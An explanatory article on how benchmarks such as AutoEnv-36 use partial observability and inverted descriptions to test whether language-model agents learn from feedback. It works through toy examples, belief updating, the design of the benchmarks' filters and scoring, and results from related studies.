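# Partial observability and misleading descriptions as tests of whether language-model agents learn from experience

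## What it means for a language-model agent to learn from experience

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose actions in an environment outside the model, such as a text game, a web browser or a company's database. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Most benchmarks measure whether the agent finishes the task. A smaller group tests whether the agent acts on what happens when it interacts with the environment or on what its model learned in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text.

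Designers of benchmarks in this smaller group often hide part of the world from the agent (partial observability) or describe the world in words that contradict its rules, so that, for example, poison heals and water harms. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods in AutoEnv-36, a collection of 36 small text worlds that AI coding agents programmed.

### The loop of observation, action and feedback

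At each step, an agent reads an observation, chooses an action, and reads the result before choosing again. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit. The table shows an episode of a made-up game. The player is in a cabin with two flasks that never run dry, needs 80 health points to open the door, and dies at zero.

| Step | Observation | Action |
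|---|---|---|
| 1 | Health 40. A flask of water and a flask of poison stand on the table. The door opens at health 80. | Drink the water |
| 2 | Health 60. Both flasks are full. | Drink the water |
| 3 | Health 80. Both flasks are full. | Open the door |
| End | You are outside. Reward: 1. | |

The language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else in the loop. It gives the model each observation, carries out the chosen action and keeps the record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the harness and model together. If the harness discards the record between episodes, using a better model will not restore it.

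In many harnesses, the model writes out some reasoning and then acts, a pattern that *ReAct* introduced (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). A "thought" of this kind only adds text to the record the model works from next. It doesn't change the environment or bring a new observation. The AutoEnv agents start from this pattern too. In the cabin, the thought before the first sip might be "water should restore my health", which nothing in the game has yet supported.

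### The parts of an environment

Zhang and colleagues define an environment by six parts, in the tradition of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward.

| Part | What it fixes | In the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Every situation the world can be in | The player's health, the contents of each flask, inside or outside |
| Actions (A) | What the agent may do | Drink from either flask, open the door |
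| Transition rule (T) | How an action changes the state | Water adds 20 health, poison takes 20 away, the door opens at 80 |
| Reward rule (R) | What the agent earns | 1 for getting out, otherwise 0 |
| Observation rule (Ω) | How much of the state the agent sees | The health reading and the labels on the flasks |
| Stopping rule (τ) | When the episode ends | Outside, dead, or ten steps gone |

The transition rule can be probabilistic. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) for the probability that the agent then observes o. The agent receives only o, not s′, and o may fit several states equally well.

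A good choice of action can depend on more than the latest observation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, over the whole history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ), where o, a and r are observations, actions and rewards. The policy π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the probability of each action given that history. For a language-model agent, the history is mostly plain text in the context, the input that the model reads before it produces its next words.

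### Where an agent can store a lesson

Learning from experience means acting better because of feedback from earlier steps or episodes. Agents can do this in three ways, which differ in where they store what they learned.

Within an episode, what the agent learns is stored in its context. After a sip of water raises the player's health, the record contains that fact, and the model reads it before making its next choice. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that the model is the same function from text to next-word probabilities before and after the sip, and only the text has changed. If the harness clears the record at the end of the episode, the agent loses what it learned.

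The harness can save information from one episode and show it to the model in later ones. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in-episode memory, which is cleared when the episode ends, from cross-episode memory, which is updated after each episode and reused in later ones. The simplest method pastes the complete records of past episodes into the next prompt and drops the oldest when space runs out. Reflexion (2023) has the model write short lessons after every episode. EvoTest rewrites both the guiding prompt and a small program that extracts the current state of the game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods, none of which changes the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues extend the same idea to the agent's own program code, which a second model can edit after inspecting failures.

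The remaining way is to change the weights. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the agent makes a batch of attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts with rewards above the batch average more probable. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares storing experience in the context with storing it in the weights. Experience in the context can be used on the very next task without training, but old and new experiences must share a limited space, and a longer input takes more computation. Lessons stored in the weights don't use up that space, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

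Researchers disagree about how much of this should be called "curiosity" or "self-evolution". Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve "curiosity" for systems that improve their predictions about the environment, choose actions in order to improve them, and retain the improvement beyond the context window. They leave open whether some computation inside the context could partly serve the same function. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, call an agent self-evolving only if its behaviour changes persistently. The broader definition of learning counts any improvement that feedback causes. It matters for interpreting benchmark scores because a benchmark that starts every attempt with a blank memory can measure only learning within the episode. AutoEnv compares models this way and tests the rewriting of prompts and code in separate experiments.

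### The same score from recall and from feedback

The agent in the cabin drank water twice and got out. It may have noticed that the first sip raised its health and concluded that it should drink again. Or it may have been set to drink twice regardless of the first sip's effect, since any large collection of text connects water with health.

Two simple programs illustrate the difficulty. The fixed program drinks whatever is labeled "water" until health reaches 80, then leaves. The testing program also starts with the water, but it checks the health reading after each sip and changes flask if health has dropped. In the cabin, both programs take the same actions in the same order and earn a reward of 1. A grader who reads both records in full will find no difference, although only the testing program uses the results of its sips to choose a flask.

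An agent's prior is what it expects before it has interacted, based on pretraining and the wording of the task. Amayuelas and colleagues warn that without a clear division between prior and experience, "improvement due to priors could be mistaken for learning". The distinction matters when the agent faces a situation that pretraining did not cover. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot with an unfamiliar command interface, where the agent has to try commands and watch which joints move. For many purposes the distinction does not matter, because an agent that already knows what water does is at least as useful as one that has to find out, and quicker.

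Scoring improvement over repeated attempts and ignoring the starting level only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues argue that an agent that improves on a familiar task may have "merely recovered knowledge already encoded during pretraining". A few moves may be enough for the model to recognise a well-known game and then rely on what it already knows. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found that scores could rise over attempts in much the same way after they had flipped, randomised or removed the rewards in the agent's record. Rising scores therefore do not by themselves prove that the agent used the feedback.

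An agent's success can also come from its prompt and have little to do with the environment. *ReAct* attributed its gains to combining reasoning with action, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task that followed.

The same worry arises when a language model has to write down the rules of a world as well as act in it. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a model proposes rules for small simulated worlds, and a procedure then revises them against recorded data. To test whether the model had simply remembered the worlds, the researchers compared a single proposal with the full procedure. Revision made a large difference in some worlds, which is decent evidence that the data mattered. In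 a world called Block, the single proposal was already good. Most runs there ended with exactly the right conventions, including some that the task description had left out. The researchers don't count this as learning from data, because the model's prior may have favoured those conventions anyway.

An agent learns from experience only if feedback causes its choices, which requires that different feedback would have led to different choices. Ordinary tasks seldom test this, because the agent's expectations usually match what happens.

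### Hiding the state and inverting the words

Suppose the designer of the cabin game removes the labels and shuffles the flasks before every episode. The agent now reads "Health 40. Two identical flasks, left and right." Water still heals, and the agent may well know this, but it can't use this knowledge to choose a flask until it sips from one and sees how its health changes.

A single observation is no longer enough to choose an action either. Suppose the left flask holds the poison. The agent sips from it and drops to 20 health, then sips from the right flask and climbs back to 40. The display is identical to the one at the start, but the agent now has a reason to choose the right flask. An agent that used only the latest display would sip from the left flask again, and would alternate between 40 and 20 until the step limit. Any fixed rule from display to action has to prefer one flask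 at health 40, and in episodes where that flask holds the poison, the agent either loops or dies.

Kaelbling and colleagues make the same argument with a robot in an office building. Without memory, the robot would take the same action at every place that looks the same. They propose that it remember its past actions and observations and summarize them as a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in.

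Inverting the description, by contrast, can leave everything visible to the agent. In this version, the cabin has its labels and health reading, but the transition rule is changed so that water takes away 20 points and poison adds 20. The fixed program's health falls from 40 to 20 to 0, and it dies. The testing program loses 20 points on its first sip, switches flasks, climbs through 40 and 60 to 80, and walks out. The fixed program gets a reward of 0 and the testing program gets 1, although their records in the ordinary cabin are identical.

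Zhang and colleagues describe the purpose of such worlds as "forcing agents to rely on interaction rather than surface wording". Li and colleagues apply the same principle in an office game where hard work gets the player nowhere and stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. When labels are missing, the agent's prior beliefs are still true but insufficient, whereas inverted labels make those beliefs misleading, so the agent does worse for as long as it relies on them.

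The two tests also differ in what the agent has to find out. The position of the water among the unlabelled flasks is shuffled between episodes, so an agent that carried it over in memory would start the next episode with a baseless preference. The inverted rule holds in every episode and is worth storing. An agent's success at one test is only weak evidence that it will succeed at the other, because it might keep careful track of hidden facts and still believe that water heals, or drop that belief at once and lose track of which flasks it has tried.

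Neither change rules out help from pretraining. A model could have learned from text to take one cautious sip from an unlabelled flask. A model that has met enough trick games might suspect an inversion after one surprise, or before drinking anything, and if the instructions state the inverted rule outright, the task becomes one of careful reading. Difficulty can also affect the results. A low score in a world with hidden or inverted features may mean only that the world was hard in other respects, and a high score that it was easy. To separate these effects, a designer has to change the visibility or the wording and hold the rest of the world constant. AutoEnv's software helps with this by keeping rules, visible information and wording in separate layers.

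## How a test environment separates its rules, its visible part and its wording

AutoEnv builds each world from three Python classes, each adding to the one beneath it. A designer can change only what the agent sees, or only how the text describes it, by rewriting one class.

### Rules, view and skin

The bottom layer, BaseEnv, holds the rules. It contains five of the six parts of an environment listed earlier, all except the observation rule. It also keeps the complete current state, including anything the agent never sees.

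ObsEnv, the middle layer, supplies the observation rule. It takes the full state and returns the part the agent may see, as structured data, not yet as sentences. It might return everything, drop certain variables, or return only what is within some distance of the player.

SkinEnv, the top layer, turns that data into something a model can read. Zhang and colleagues use text for AutoEnv-36, though they also tried skins made of generated images. The same data can have many skins, so one set of rules could appear as a dungeon or a warehouse. When the agent acts, BaseEnv updates the state and computes the reward, ObsEnv selects data from the new state, and SkinEnv writes the next observation.

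One of the worlds, ColumnStrategy, is a version of the board game Connect Four. Its specification exposes the board, the opponent's last move, the number of moves made and the step limit. Its skin prints the board as digits, with a key showing that 1 is the agent, 2 the opponent and 0 an empty space. The opponent wins if it can, blocks the agent if it must, and otherwise picks a column at random. This policy is not among the exposed items, but Zhang and colleagues still class the world as fully observable. Observability concerns the state of the game, and an agent can see the whole state without knowing the rules.

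SkinEnv handles only some of the wording the agent sees. The agent also receives a page of instructions and a list of actions with descriptions, which are stored in separate files. A designer could invert every word in the skin and still reveal the inversion in the instructions.

### One small world in four versions

In an invented example, the world is a three-by-three grid of squares. The player starts in the south-west corner and has six moves, each to a neighbouring square, to reach the exit in the north-east corner. The centre square and the north-west corner are deadly, and the rest are safe. BaseEnv stores a safe square as 0 and a deadly one as 1, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit.

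Suppose the designer writes two versions of ObsEnv, one that passes on the whole map and one that passes on only the squares next to the player. The designer also writes two skins. The aligned skin prints "grass" for 0 and "fire" for 1, and the inverted skin swaps the two words. The table shows what the agent reads before its first move.

| | Full view | Partial view |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned wording** | North row: fire, grass, exit. Middle row: grass, fire, grass. South row: you, grass, grass. | North of you: grass. East of you: grass. |
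| **Inverted wording** | North row: grass, fire, exit. Middle row: fire, grass, fire. South row: you, fire, fire. | North of you: fire. East of you: fire. |

The shortest way out is east, east, north, north in every version, because BaseEnv is the same.

With aligned wording and a full view, the agent can read this route off the map. With a partial view, north and east look equally good. If the agent goes north, it finds fire on both sides ahead and has to turn back. It then has exactly enough moves left to get out.

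The inverted map contains as much information as the aligned one, and an agent that knew of the swap could translate the words back. An agent that doesn't know reads that there is fire on both sides and has to step into it anyway. If it goes east, it survives, and the description now puts grass to the north and more fire to the east. An agent that still relies on the words steps onto the grass and dies, while one that uses the result of its first move continues through the fire to the exit.

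The inverted partial view combines both difficulties. An agent that first goes north finds grass on both sides ahead. It has to conclude from one harmless step through fire that it should turn around and walk through more fire.

The four versions therefore keep the rest of the world constant, as long as the instructions also stay the same. The designer still needs enough attempts to average out luck.

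Each world in AutoEnv-36 has its own rules, so the worlds do not form matched sets like this one. An inverted world and an aligned world differ in much more than their wording. The nearest thing to a matched set is a separate experiment in which Zhang and colleagues took three aligned worlds and flipped only their display.

### From a theme to a playable world

Every AutoEnv world starts as a theme, a short idea written by a language model. One theme puts the player in a surreal dream, moving between rooms through coloured doors and looking for a portal that wakes them up. The pipeline expands the theme into a description of the goals, rules, variables and rewards, then converts that description into a specification file with separate entries for the rules, the observation and the skin.

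Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run software, then turn the file into the three classes. In the main experiment, the model was Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The agents also write a generator that produces levels and a validator that checks them and estimates the highest reward available on each. They run the code, read the error messages and edit the code for up to 40 rounds.

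For 25 of the 100 themes, a human reviewer pointed out what was vague and a model rewrote the theme. One theme, a dream, originally had "weird physics". In the revised version, the red and blue doors swap destinations in anti-gravity rooms, and the player must wait a turn in time-slow rooms before any door will open. The room layout stays the same in every episode, but the key to the portal moves.

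Each finished program has to pass three checks:

- **Execution.** A simple ReAct agent plays for a short while, and the pipeline drops any world that crashes or hangs.
- **Level generation.** The generator produces up to 15 levels, and the validator tests such things as whether the player can reach the goal.
- **Reliability.** Two ReAct agents play the world, one using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the other the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently earns more, the pipeline treats the rewards as close to random and discards the world.

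Zhang and colleagues report the pass rates as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | Themes | Passed execution | Passed level generation | Passed reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 75 | 66 | 64 | 45 |
| Human review | 25 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 87 | 65 |

Each world cost $4.12 on average. The reliability check removed 22 worlds, more than the other two checks combined, and 19 of the 22 came from themes that no human had reviewed. Many of those worlds may well have been broken, since Zhang and colleagues found that human review helped mainly by reducing inconsistent rules.

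Surveys differ on how mature this kind of checking is. Li and colleagues, in their survey of agent environments, consider correctness well established compared with other qualities, such as the diversity and realism of generated worlds. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, argues that each verification method is specific to its own domain, so there is no shared standard for a "correct" environment. The problem is acute for AutoEnv because its worlds are invented. A simulated shop can be compared with a real one, but a dream with coloured doors has no real counterpart, so the pipeline relies on how two models score instead.

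### The 36 selected worlds

From the 65 survivors, Zhang and colleagues selected 36 that covered a range of rules and were neither trivial nor too hard. These have 358 levels between them. Half of the worlds give a single reward for success at the end, and half add up rewards along the way. Sorted by view and wording, they divide as follows:

| | Full view | Partial view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
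| Aligned wording | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Inverted wording | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 21 | 36 |

Only two worlds invert the wording and also show the agent everything, so they provide very little evidence about the effect of inversion by itself.

The labels are also rough. A separate list of the skills each world requires marks WeatherControl, UndergroundCity and DreamSequence as counterintuitive or inverted, although all three count as aligned. Both labels could be reasonable. In DreamSequence, for example, it is strange that doors swap destinations, but calling the room "anti-gravity" is not false.

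Deceptive Grid World, one of the six worlds with inverted wording and a partial view, is a ten-by-ten grid with a single true goal tile. The agent starts on a random floor tile and has 30 steps to reach the goal. It sees only the five-by-five area around it, which is at most a quarter of the grid. Walking between opposite corners takes 18 moves, which leaves some steps for testing suspicious tiles but not nearly enough to try them all.

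The instructions for this world call it "deceptive" and warn that symbols "may not reliably indicate how tiles behave". They also advise the agent to explore cautiously and probe candidate goal tiles systematically. The agent therefore already knows that appearances can mislead and only has to discover which ones do and how. If it tests a tile before trusting it, it may just be following instructions. An agent in the fire-and-grass world gets no such help, so a fair comparison between the two kinds of world would have to include the warning in both or in neither.

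### Scoring against an estimated maximum

Rewards in different worlds come on different scales. A maze may give a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, while a farm gives a reward for every harvest. To average across worlds, Zhang and colleagues use normalised reward, which is the agent's reward divided by the validator's estimate of the highest reward available on that level. An agent that gets 30 when the estimate is 40 scores 75%. In a world that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is the success rate.

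The estimate can be too low, which lets an agent score above 100%. This happened in InterDimension, a trading game in which the agent swaps goods and currencies between three dimensions, typically over 40 steps. The validator estimates the maximum with a rough search for profitable trades and cautious assumptions about how often the agent will earn bonuses. The actual reward rule is more generous because it adds every gain and never subtracts a loss. An agent that gains 60, loses 50, gains 60, loses 50 and gains 60 again finishes only 80 ahead but collects 180 in profit rewards. If the validator had put the maximum at 120, the agent would score 150%. GPT-5 averaged about 139% in this world.

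Zhang and colleagues attribute such scores to a conservative estimate rather than a bug. That explains the percentage, but the rule still favours an agent that churns its holdings over one that steadily builds wealth. An overestimate is harder to notice because it lowers every agent's score without producing impossible numbers.

Errors in the estimated maximum reward matter little when comparing two models on the same level, because the same number divides both rewards. They matter more when comparing scores across worlds, such as between the eight inverted worlds and the 28 aligned ones. The problem doesn't arise in the fire-and-grass world, because the maximum is 1 in all four versions.

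### What the reliability check may discard

The reliability check rests on the sensible idea that a better model should usually do better. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate version of this idea to nine benchmarks made up of separate questions. They looked for questions on which models' results conflicted with their results on the other questions, and experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark. Up to 84% of these had real flaws. The grader for one arithmetic question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalised models for copying the question's own notation.

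AutoEnv's check is meant to find random rewards, but it is better at catching reversed ones. If rewards were random, the weaker model would outscore the stronger one only about half the time, so at least half of such worlds should pass. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) note in *Inverse Scaling* that switching the answers to a set of true-or-false questions would almost certainly make larger models look worse.

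A world with consistent rules and non-random rewards can produce the same pattern, with the weaker agent scoring higher, if its descriptions are misleading. In the inverted fire-and-grass world, an agent that understands and trusts the text steps onto the grass and dies every time. An agent that can't understand the text and moves at random escapes in 5 of 108 cases. AutoEnv's check would discard this world if DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved like the first agent and GPT-4o-mini like the second, even though the world tests what inverted worlds are meant to test, whether an agent can learn from experience that the text is wrong.

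This is an inference from the design of the check. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 22 discarded worlds had inverted wording, but they list "imperfect reliability verification" among their limitations.

Earlier work found this pattern in simpler tasks. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry redefined familiar symbols, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. In every family of models they tested, the largest did worse than the smallest. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every example in a sample, so the task itself was not at fault. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested the same weakness with Python code that swaps the names of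 two standard functions, "len" and "print". Models preferred the usual continuation, which the swap had made wrong, and larger models did worse.

However, these were older models, and they answered with no chance to act and see the result. The trend also depends on which models are compared. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models on the contest's eleven tasks and found that performance kept falling with size on only four.

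A more recent result could support either side. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models several worked examples of a false scientific rule, then asked a question whose correct answer was the real-world fact. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model they compared, ordinary learning from examples improved by 27.4 points, while resistance to the false rule fell by 3.46 points. The larger model was therefore misled slightly more often, but by following the evidence in its prompt. In an inverted world, that evidence includes the results of the agent's own actions, and following it is correct. A stronger model might then notice the swap sooner, and the check would do no harm.

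The worlds left after filtering don't show whether the filter removed inverted worlds that misled the stronger model more than the weaker one. GPT-4o-mini outscored DeepSeek-V3.1 in two of the 28 aligned worlds and in none of the eight inverted ones, with one tie. A filter that removed those inverted worlds would leave this pattern, but the pattern could also arise by chance, or because no inverted world misled the stronger model more to begin with.

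Truong and colleagues treat a suspicious result as a reason for human review, not automatic removal. They warn that models' scores on a question can also run opposite to their scores on the others because it measures a different ability. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, whereas AutoEnv uses two models. For an inverted world, the designer could also run an easy follow-up test by telling both models about the swap and letting them play again. If the stronger model then scores higher, the wording probably held it back before, and the world is worth keeping.

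## Hiding part of the state

An agent that sees only part of the world has to remember what it saw earlier, because the current display may not repeat it. It also has to infer what it can't see from what it can, and take some actions to gather information, even when they bring it no nearer to the goal. An agent with a full view can often skip these steps. The inference was easy in the cabin with unlabelled flasks, because one sip identified both. Evidence is often weaker, and the agent then has to weigh it.

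### A key behind one of three doors

Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent update its belief, the probability it gives to each state, at every step. After taking action a and observing o, it replaces the old belief b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T and O are again the probabilities of transitions and observations. The sum gives the probability of each new state before the agent looks, and multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that fit the observation. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent then divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

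Suppose a key lies behind the left, middle or right door, and the agent may open only one. It has a metal detector that beeps with probability 0.8 at the door with the key and 0.1 at any other door. Just before each reading, a caretaker behind the doors tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps whatever is behind the left and middle doors.

The agent holds the detector to the left door and hears a beep. The coin toss made no difference this time, because the left and middle doors were equally likely to begin with. Multiplying each door's starting probability of 1/3 by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then dividing by the total, gives 80% for the left door, 10% for the middle and 10% for the right.

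The agent tries the left door again. The coin toss now matters, and it leaves the left and middle doors each with a 45% chance of having the key. This time the detector stays silent, which has probability 0.2 if the key is on the left and 0.9 if it isn't. Multiplying each door's probability by the matching probability of silence gives 0.09, 0.405 and 0.09, and dividing these by their total gives the last row of the table.

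| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the beep | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After the second coin toss | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| After the silence | 15% | 69% | 15% |

The agent should open the middle door, which it has never tested. An agent that remembered both readings perfectly but ignored the caretaker would put 47% on the left door and open that one. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their belief-tracking algorithm made the same mistake because they had accidentally left out the prediction step.

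The example also shows how much a reading is worth. An agent that opens a door without taking a reading finds the key a third of the time. If it takes one reading first, it gets a beep a third of the time, and the key is then behind the left door with 80% probability. If there is no beep, its best choice is either of the other two doors, each with a 45% chance. The reading raises its overall chance of finding the key to 57%, so it is worth taking if it reduces the agent's reward by less than about 23% of the key's value.

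A correct belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing well, so two agents with different histories but the same belief have the same best action. A language-model agent usually has a text record instead of a table of probabilities. It must either work out something equivalent to the belief each time it acts or write down an estimate and keep it up to date. It also seldom knows T and O, so it has to guess them from the task's wording or learn them by acting.

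### Ways to restrict what an agent sees

A local window shows only the area around the player, as in Deceptive Grid World. *EvoEmpirBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a nine-by-nine maze that players uncovered by walking, all with the same restricted view. Human players got out 90% of the time, in about 21 steps on average. GPT-4.1, the best model without added memory software, got out 73% of the time and took 34 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet uncovered more of the map than people did (83% against 78%) but got out only 69% of the time, so seeing more of the maze did not guarantee success. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

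Other designers hide a particular variable no matter where the player stands. For example, a locked box may look the same as an unlocked one until the player tries the lid. The agent has to know which action would reveal the hidden variable, and a wider view doesn't help.

When signals are noisy, an observation may be wrong, like the detector's beep. Looking at the same thing again is then useful, which it wouldn't be if displays were reliable. If looking also uses up energy, points or turns, the agent has to decide when it knows enough.

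Finally, the designer can show the agent only the answers to its own questions. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) built 474 such games for *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In a simple one, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the agent may ask whether it is odd, greater than 2, or equal to a particular number. In some of the games, the agent has to work out a hidden rule from examples. The belief update can handle this too, by treating the rule as a part of the state that never changes.

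### Worlds that keep their secrets

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines most of these restrictions in one grid game. The player has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees a five-by-five area, in which the program misreports up to a fifth of the cells on average. Some cells have no settled contents until the player spends energy to measure them. The player can also spend energy to widen its view for one step. Special tiles may produce a key fragment when the player has plenty of energy but can turn into a hazard when energy is low, and the player isn't told this rule.

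The world also changes during play. Hazards spread, the program moves the player to another part of the board every 50 steps, and after 100 steps the player's own actions become less reliable or more expensive. Five models played 50 random games on each size of board, with these success rates:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
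| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Chance typically moves a rate based on 50 games by about seven points, so the order of the four leading models means little. The general decline on larger boards is also hard to interpret, because board size affects more than how much is hidden. The window covers at most 25 of the 36 cells on the smallest board and 25 of the 100 on the largest, but a larger board also makes the walk longer and gives the world more time to change.

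In a further experiment, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied visibility by changing the share of unsettled cells, with the other disturbances switched off. GPT-5.2 did much worse once a few cells were unsettled. Gemini 3 Pro did better at middle levels, and GPT-5 mini did best at the highest level, where it measured 2.6 times per game on average. They suggest that GPT-5 mini starts to probe systematically only when the uncertainty is obvious. That may be right, but they ran five games per setting, so a single game changes a model's success rate by 20 points.

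Success rates also don't show what the agent learned about its world along the way. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* They gave agents a set of tasks followed by a quiz, a method they call Task-to-Quiz, in 30 generated text worlds of rooms, containers, locks and keys. The tasks in each world are chosen to lead the agent through every place it can reach. The quiz covers where objects are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open or locked. If an agent never had a chance to see the evidence for an answer, a program marks the question as unanswerable for that agent.

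GPT-5.1 finished 69% of the tasks and got 50% of the quiz right, while Qwen3-32B finished 34% of the tasks and got 59% of the quiz right. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent knows. But the scoring may exaggerate this contrast. An agent that finishes fewer tasks probably sees less of the world, so more of its questions become unanswerable, and it can get those right by saying it doesn't know.

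The same problem affects their explanation of the low scores. GPT-5.1 scored 63% on the locations of objects, which an agent can see at a glance, but 36% on properties such as whether a box is locked, which it has to learn by trying to open the box. Liu and colleagues blame a lack of exploration more than poor recall. Yet an agent that never touched the box could still have earned the point by recognising that it had no evidence, so some of these errors may be unsupported guesses. All 30 worlds hide information in the same way, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better the agents would do if nothing were hidden.

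### The same task with the hidden part revealed

AutoEnv-36's full-view and partial-view scores come from different worlds, so they can't show how much hiding part of the state reduces an agent's performance. Three other experiments come much closer to measuring this, because they test the same model on the same kind of task with and without part of the state hidden.

*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) uses two or more versions of several small tasks. Its block-stacking task is the clearest test of hidden state. The agent rearranges coloured blocks and can keep one spare block in an inventory. In the basic version, the agent knows what the inventory holds at the start, and in the other it has to look.

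*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in simulated workplaces described in text. Normally, the agent has to explore to find objects and their properties. For comparison, the researchers gave it the complete environment graph, which lists every room, object and property and how they are connected. They report the effect on several kinds of task, including tool use, where the agent might need to find a cloth before it can clean a table, and implicit collaboration, where it has to realise that an object is too heavy for one agent and bring in a partner, although the instruction doesn't mention one.

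For their query games, Fan and colleagues gave the model a list of every legal question with its answer, so it only had to work out the solution. The table shows success rates from all three experiments.

| Task | Model | Part hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking, one stack | Gemini 2.0 Flash with ReAct | 22% | 68% |
| Block stacking, one stack | Gemini 2.0 Flash with InfoSeeker | 62% | 82% |
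| GroundAct, tool use | Qwen2.5-72B | 56.4% | 84.0% |
| GroundAct, implicit collaboration | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.4% | 42.5% |
| GroundAct, implicit collaboration | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Query games | GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| Query games | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 70.8% |

In block stacking, the agents could easily find what was hidden by inspecting the inventory. InfoSeeker, Fang and Ke's method, makes the model plan some information-gathering actions before each attempt at the task and then summarise what they revealed. Warning the ReAct agent about the uncertainty raised its score in the hidden version only from 22% to 28%, so the agent seems to have needed a push to gather information.

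InfoSeeker had no advantage when the task involved several stacks. It solved 34% of the hidden version, against 36% for the best ordinary planner. Fang and Ke's headline gain of 74 points comes from a robot arm with a miscalibrated controller, where the agent could see the arm's position but didn't know how commands moved it. With GPT-4o in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gain on that task was 10 points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may look for missing information without being prompted.

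In GroundAct, the complete graph improved tool use but worsened implicit collaboration at every model size tested. Wang and colleagues explain that tool use depends on search, which the graph makes unnecessary, while collaboration depends on noticing one relevant fact, such as an object's weight, among many irrelevant ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the graph adds a lot of text as well as information, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues write elsewhere that in multi-agent tasks one model controls all the agents "with full state visibility". If that includes the objects, the graph may have added little except length in the collaboration tasks.

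In the query games, revealing everything made little difference. The scores of the other two models in the comparison, Qwen3-max and DeepSeek-3.2, changed by about three points in opposite directions. If the agents had mostly failed by asking the wrong questions, revealing everything should have helped much more. Most of the difficulty seems to be in working out the answer from the evidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 316 games by sending a message in the wrong format, a failure unrelated to evidence. If that count covers all 2,370 games in the main test, these losses make up about half of the model's failures.

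The models were also poor at judging which evidence they needed. Fan and colleagues showed them the complete list of observations, asked which were unnecessary, deleted those, and ran the game again. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded 83% of the list, and its success rate fell from 71% to 49%. A model that makes this mistake will also have trouble deciding which observations are worth making.

### Memory or inference?

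These scores might reflect the limits of an agent's memory rather than its ability to make inferences. A long game produces a long record, and an agent may fail because the record no longer fits in its context or because its memory software kept the wrong parts. A better harness would then raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

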